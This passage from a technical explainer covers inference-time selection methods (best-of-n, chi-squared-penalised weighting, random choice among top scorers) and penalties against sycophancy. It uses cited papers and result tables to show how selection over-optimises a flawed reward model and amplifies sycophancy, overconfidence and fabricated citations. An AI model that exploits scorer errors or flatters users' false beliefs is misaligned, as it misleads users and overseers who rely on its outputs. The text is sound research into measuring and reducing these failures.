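where χ² is half the average of (w − 1)² over the base model's outputs. This penalty rises steeply for large weights. The solution is

w = (score − t)/β

for outputs that score above a cutoff t, and zero for the rest. The cutoff is whatever makes the weights average 1.

Suppose four kinds of answer are equally common and score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With β = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.5 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the method returns an answer scoring 0.6 in 25% of cases and one scoring 0.8 in 75%. If there is also a worthless answer that scores 1.0 by mistake and has a base probability of 1 in 1,000, its weight is about 5 and the method returns it 0.5% of the time. Best-of-1,000 would return it 63% of the time.

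To draw from this distribution, the program first estimates t from a batch of candidates. It then uses rejection sampling, which means it goes through a batch, accepts each candidate with probability w divided by the largest possible weight, and returns the first one it accepts. In the example the largest weight is 5, so the program has a 20% chance of accepting an answer that scores 0.6 and a 60% chance of accepting one that scores 0.8. It needs about five candidates on average. Exponential weights would have a much higher maximum, so rejection sampling could require exponentially many candidates.

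When β is near ε/√C, the method's regret matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. For any fixed β, the guarantee holds no matter how many candidates the program draws. C and ε are unknown in practice, so an engineer has to tune β.

Huang and colleagues tested the method with 20,000 responses per prompt. The table shows the percentage change in the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, relative to a single response. The MMLU results cover only that benchmark's mathematics and chemistry questions.

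| Reward model | Method | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | InferenceTimePessimism | +0.9% | −0.7% | +3.4% |
| OASST, 1.4B | Best-of-8,192 | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | InferenceTimePessimism | +5.6% | +14.3% | +18.4% |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | Best-of-8,192 | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM, 3B | InferenceTimePessimism | +12.0% | +24.5% | +41.5% |
| Llama-RM, 3B | Best-of-8,192 | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
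| ArmoRM, 7B | InferenceTimePessimism | +12.4% | +21.1% | +26.7% |
| ArmoRM, 7B | Best-of-8,192 | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

InferenceTimePessimism did better in eight of the 12 comparisons, but many of the differences are not statistically significant. The gain was clearest with the weakest scorer on GSM8K. The comparison is uneven because the researchers used the best β for their own method but fixed best-of-n at 8,192 candidates. A single draw has a change of zero by definition, so a smaller n could have avoided the 5.6% losses. The results show that the new method degrades less with a large n, which is useful when nobody knows the right n, but not that it beats best-of-n with a tuned n.

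### Why win rate gives a different verdict

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) concludes that best-of-n with a tuned n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The two papers' theorems don't contradict each other, because they define success and error differently.

The newer paper evaluates a method by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which its answer beats the base model's. It measures the scorer's error by how often the scorer ranks the worse of two base-model outputs higher. Multiplying all the scores by ten changes ε, but it doesn't change this error rate or which output best-of-n picks.

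Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, so selection can raise the rate of disagreements by a factor of at most n. A larger n allows more disagreements, but it also shrinks the part of the target's distribution that best-of-n can't fully reproduce because it would need weights larger than roughly n. Sriraman and Block prove that no method can avoid both problems, and that best-of-n at its best n is only slightly worse than the best possible balance between them.

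Average quality depends on how bad the bad answers are, whereas win rate depends only on how often they occur. Suppose the base model's answers are worth between 0.79 and 0.81, with an average of 0.80. A selection rule returns answers worth 0.85 nine times in ten and answers worth 0 otherwise. It wins 90% of comparisons with the base model, yet average quality falls to 0.765. Earlier lower bounds for average quality rely on a few rare outputs with large differences in true reward, and such outputs barely affect the win rate.

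For questions with right and wrong answers, win rate and average true reward agree, because the win rate is one half plus half the gain in accuracy. Tuned best-of-n is near-optimal under both measures. Sriraman and Block consider win rate more natural for open-ended tasks, since people usually compare answers and nobody observes a numerical true reward. This is a good argument for a chat service that competes on user preference, but a weaker one where a single bad answer can do serious damage, because raters' preferences don't measure how much damage an answer does.

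Best-of-n can still over-optimise under win rate if n is too large. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a variant that draws n candidates and picks one at random from the top 1/M by score. With 1,000 candidates and M = 16, it picks from the top 63. However large n is, no output becomes more than M times as likely as in a single draw, so extra candidates only make the cutoff more precise. They also construct cases in which the χ² method's win-rate regret is many times that of this variant. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the variant on a language model.

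The table compares all these rules using the scorer that rewards references, and gives the lowest rate of fabricated citations each rule can reach. The last three rows assume many candidates, and the χ² row uses the score quantile as the score.

| Rule | Best setting | Fabricated citations | With many more candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n = 5 | 3.1% | Rises towards 50% |
| Best-of-Poisson | 5.7 candidates on average | 3.7% | Rises towards 50% |
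| Soft best-of-n | λ = 5.9 | 3.9% | Stays the same |
| χ² penalty | Cutoff at the 47th percentile | 1.9% | Stays the same |
| Random pick from the top 1/M | M = 2 | 1.0% | Stays the same |

Picking at random from the top half does best because this scorer is useful only for avoiding the bottom half. The rule drops that half and gives the top 1% no advantage over the rest of the top half. With a perfectly accurate scorer and normally distributed quality, the same rule would gain only 0.80 standard deviations over the average, while best-of-16 would gain 1.77. Choosing between the rules therefore requires knowing how quality changes with the score, especially near the top.

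### Penalising an unwanted trait

An engineer who knows which trait is unwanted can take a more direct approach and subtract a penalty from the score of every answer that has it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia) derives the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with a user's false belief. For a single prompt, let r be the reward and β the strength of the KL penalty in training. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's answers that agree with the false belief, and m₀ the average over its answers that correct it.

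1. Ideal training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, so agreement rises if m₁ is larger.
2. Among the distributions in which agreement doesn't rise, the one closest to the trained model in KL divergence lowers the total probability of the agreeing answers to its original level. It leaves the relative probabilities within each group alone, because changing those would add divergence without affecting agreement.
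3. Subtracting φ from the reward of every agreeing answer divides the odds of agreement by exp(φ/β). The required penalty is therefore

φ = β ln(m₁/m₀)

and it is zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. Suppose 30% of the base model's answers agree with the user, all agreeing answers have a reward of 1.0, all correcting ones have 0.6, and β is 0.2. Ideal training raises agreement to 76%, and a penalty of 0.4 keeps it at 30%. The user still gets the base model's own sycophancy.

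Best-of-n needs a different penalty because it uses only the ranking. With two draws, selection leaves the rate of agreement unchanged if an agreeing answer beats a correcting one exactly half the time. The penalty should therefore be the median difference in score between a random agreeing answer and a random correcting one. For larger n, the right penalty depends increasingly on the top scorers in each group, so an engineer has to recalculate it whenever n changes.

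An early best-of-n test suggests that penalising sycophancy in the reward can reduce it. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity. They subtracted the probe's output from the reward, and best-of-n then selected less sycophantic comments on poems. The models are now old, and the test doesn't establish what happens to other traits.

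### When a penalty raises another trait

Lamparth and colleagues call one such side effect "reward bias substitution", in which correcting for one bias shifts selection toward another trait without improving true quality. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama model mentioned earlier with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 reward points per 100 tokens, with four runs for each penalty.

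| Measure | No length penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change, and any change in sycophancy was not statistically significant. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

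The Lande equation gives a simple explanation for the rise in confidence. Part of the change in confidence is the selection gradient on length multiplied by the covariance of length and confidence. Hedges add words, so longer answers may well express less confidence, which would make the covariance negative. A length penalty also makes the gradient negative, so the product would be positive. If both traits have a standard deviation of 1, a gradient of −0.5 and a covariance of −0.3 raise confidence by 0.15. Lamparth and colleagues offer a similar account, in which penalising length discourages hedging and reward models favour confident wording. The fall in accuracy is harder to explain this way. Shorter answers may have given the model less room to recall and check facts.

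Correcting a score for one trait can also make best-of-n select more strongly for the others, because the overall strength of selection depends on n and not on the scorer. Suppose a score is the sum of quality, a length bonus and a confidence bonus, which are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Best-of-16 raises each by 1.02 standard deviations on average. If a correction removes the length bonus, quality and the confidence bonus each rise by 1.25 instead, so the selected answers are better but also more overconfident.

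Ordinary tests of a corrected scorer can miss unwanted effects. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measure computed on fixed test data can always distinguish a clean success from a substitution, an overcorrection or a success with side effects, even if the data include the true quality of every answer. They construct four cases with the same test data, scorer and correction but different base models, and each case has a different one of these four outcomes.

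The Price equation helps explain the result, because selection acts on covariances among the base model's own outputs, and a fixed test set of other models' answers may not have the same covariances. Measuring quality and the other traits after selection or training distinguishes the four outcomes. For best-of-n, a forecast from a large labelled pool of the base model's own outputs also distinguishes them. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to establish a clean success. Twelve came with reports of better outputs but no tracking of a stated set of other traits.

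Their own best-of-n tests don't establish substitution either. They re-evaluated two published corrections with five reward models. One correction estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts that relationship. When prompts were pooled, it cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, from 0.316 to 0.037. The pooled result greatly overstated the improvement, because within prompts the four newest reward models ended up with negative correlations, three of them larger in absolute value than before the correction.

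True quality fell by more than the margin of error in two best-of-n tests, one of which showed a 3.6-point drop in GSM8K accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure other traits in these tests, so the falls could reflect overcorrection rather than substitution. The other correction, which removes a direction found by a linear probe, still improved true quality with four of the five reward models.

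### What each method needs to know

| Method | Needed in advance | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n or Best-of-Poisson, tuned | True quality of a sample that includes high scorers | A later increase in the number of candidates brings back over-optimisation |
| Soft best-of-n | The same, to set λ | A poorly chosen λ favours the highest scores too strongly |
| InferenceTimePessimism | The same, to set β, and scores whose numerical differences are meaningful | Rescaling the scores changes the effect of β |
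| Random pick from the top 1/M | The same, to set M | It ignores useful differences among the top scorers |
| Trait penalty | Which answers have the trait, and their scores on each prompt | Other traits may rise |

A trait penalty is the only one of these changes that an engineer can set without labels of true quality, but the engineer still needs those labels to check whether it improves the answers. Two methods from earlier sections use assumptions in place of labels. Maximin search is based on the assumption that similar prefixes have similar scoring errors, and entropic particle filtering is based on the assumption that early scores are less reliable.

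If an engineer samples many outputs from the base model in use and records each one's score, true quality, length, confidence and agreement, they can use the same data to choose n, λ, β or M and to predict how each choice will affect the other traits.
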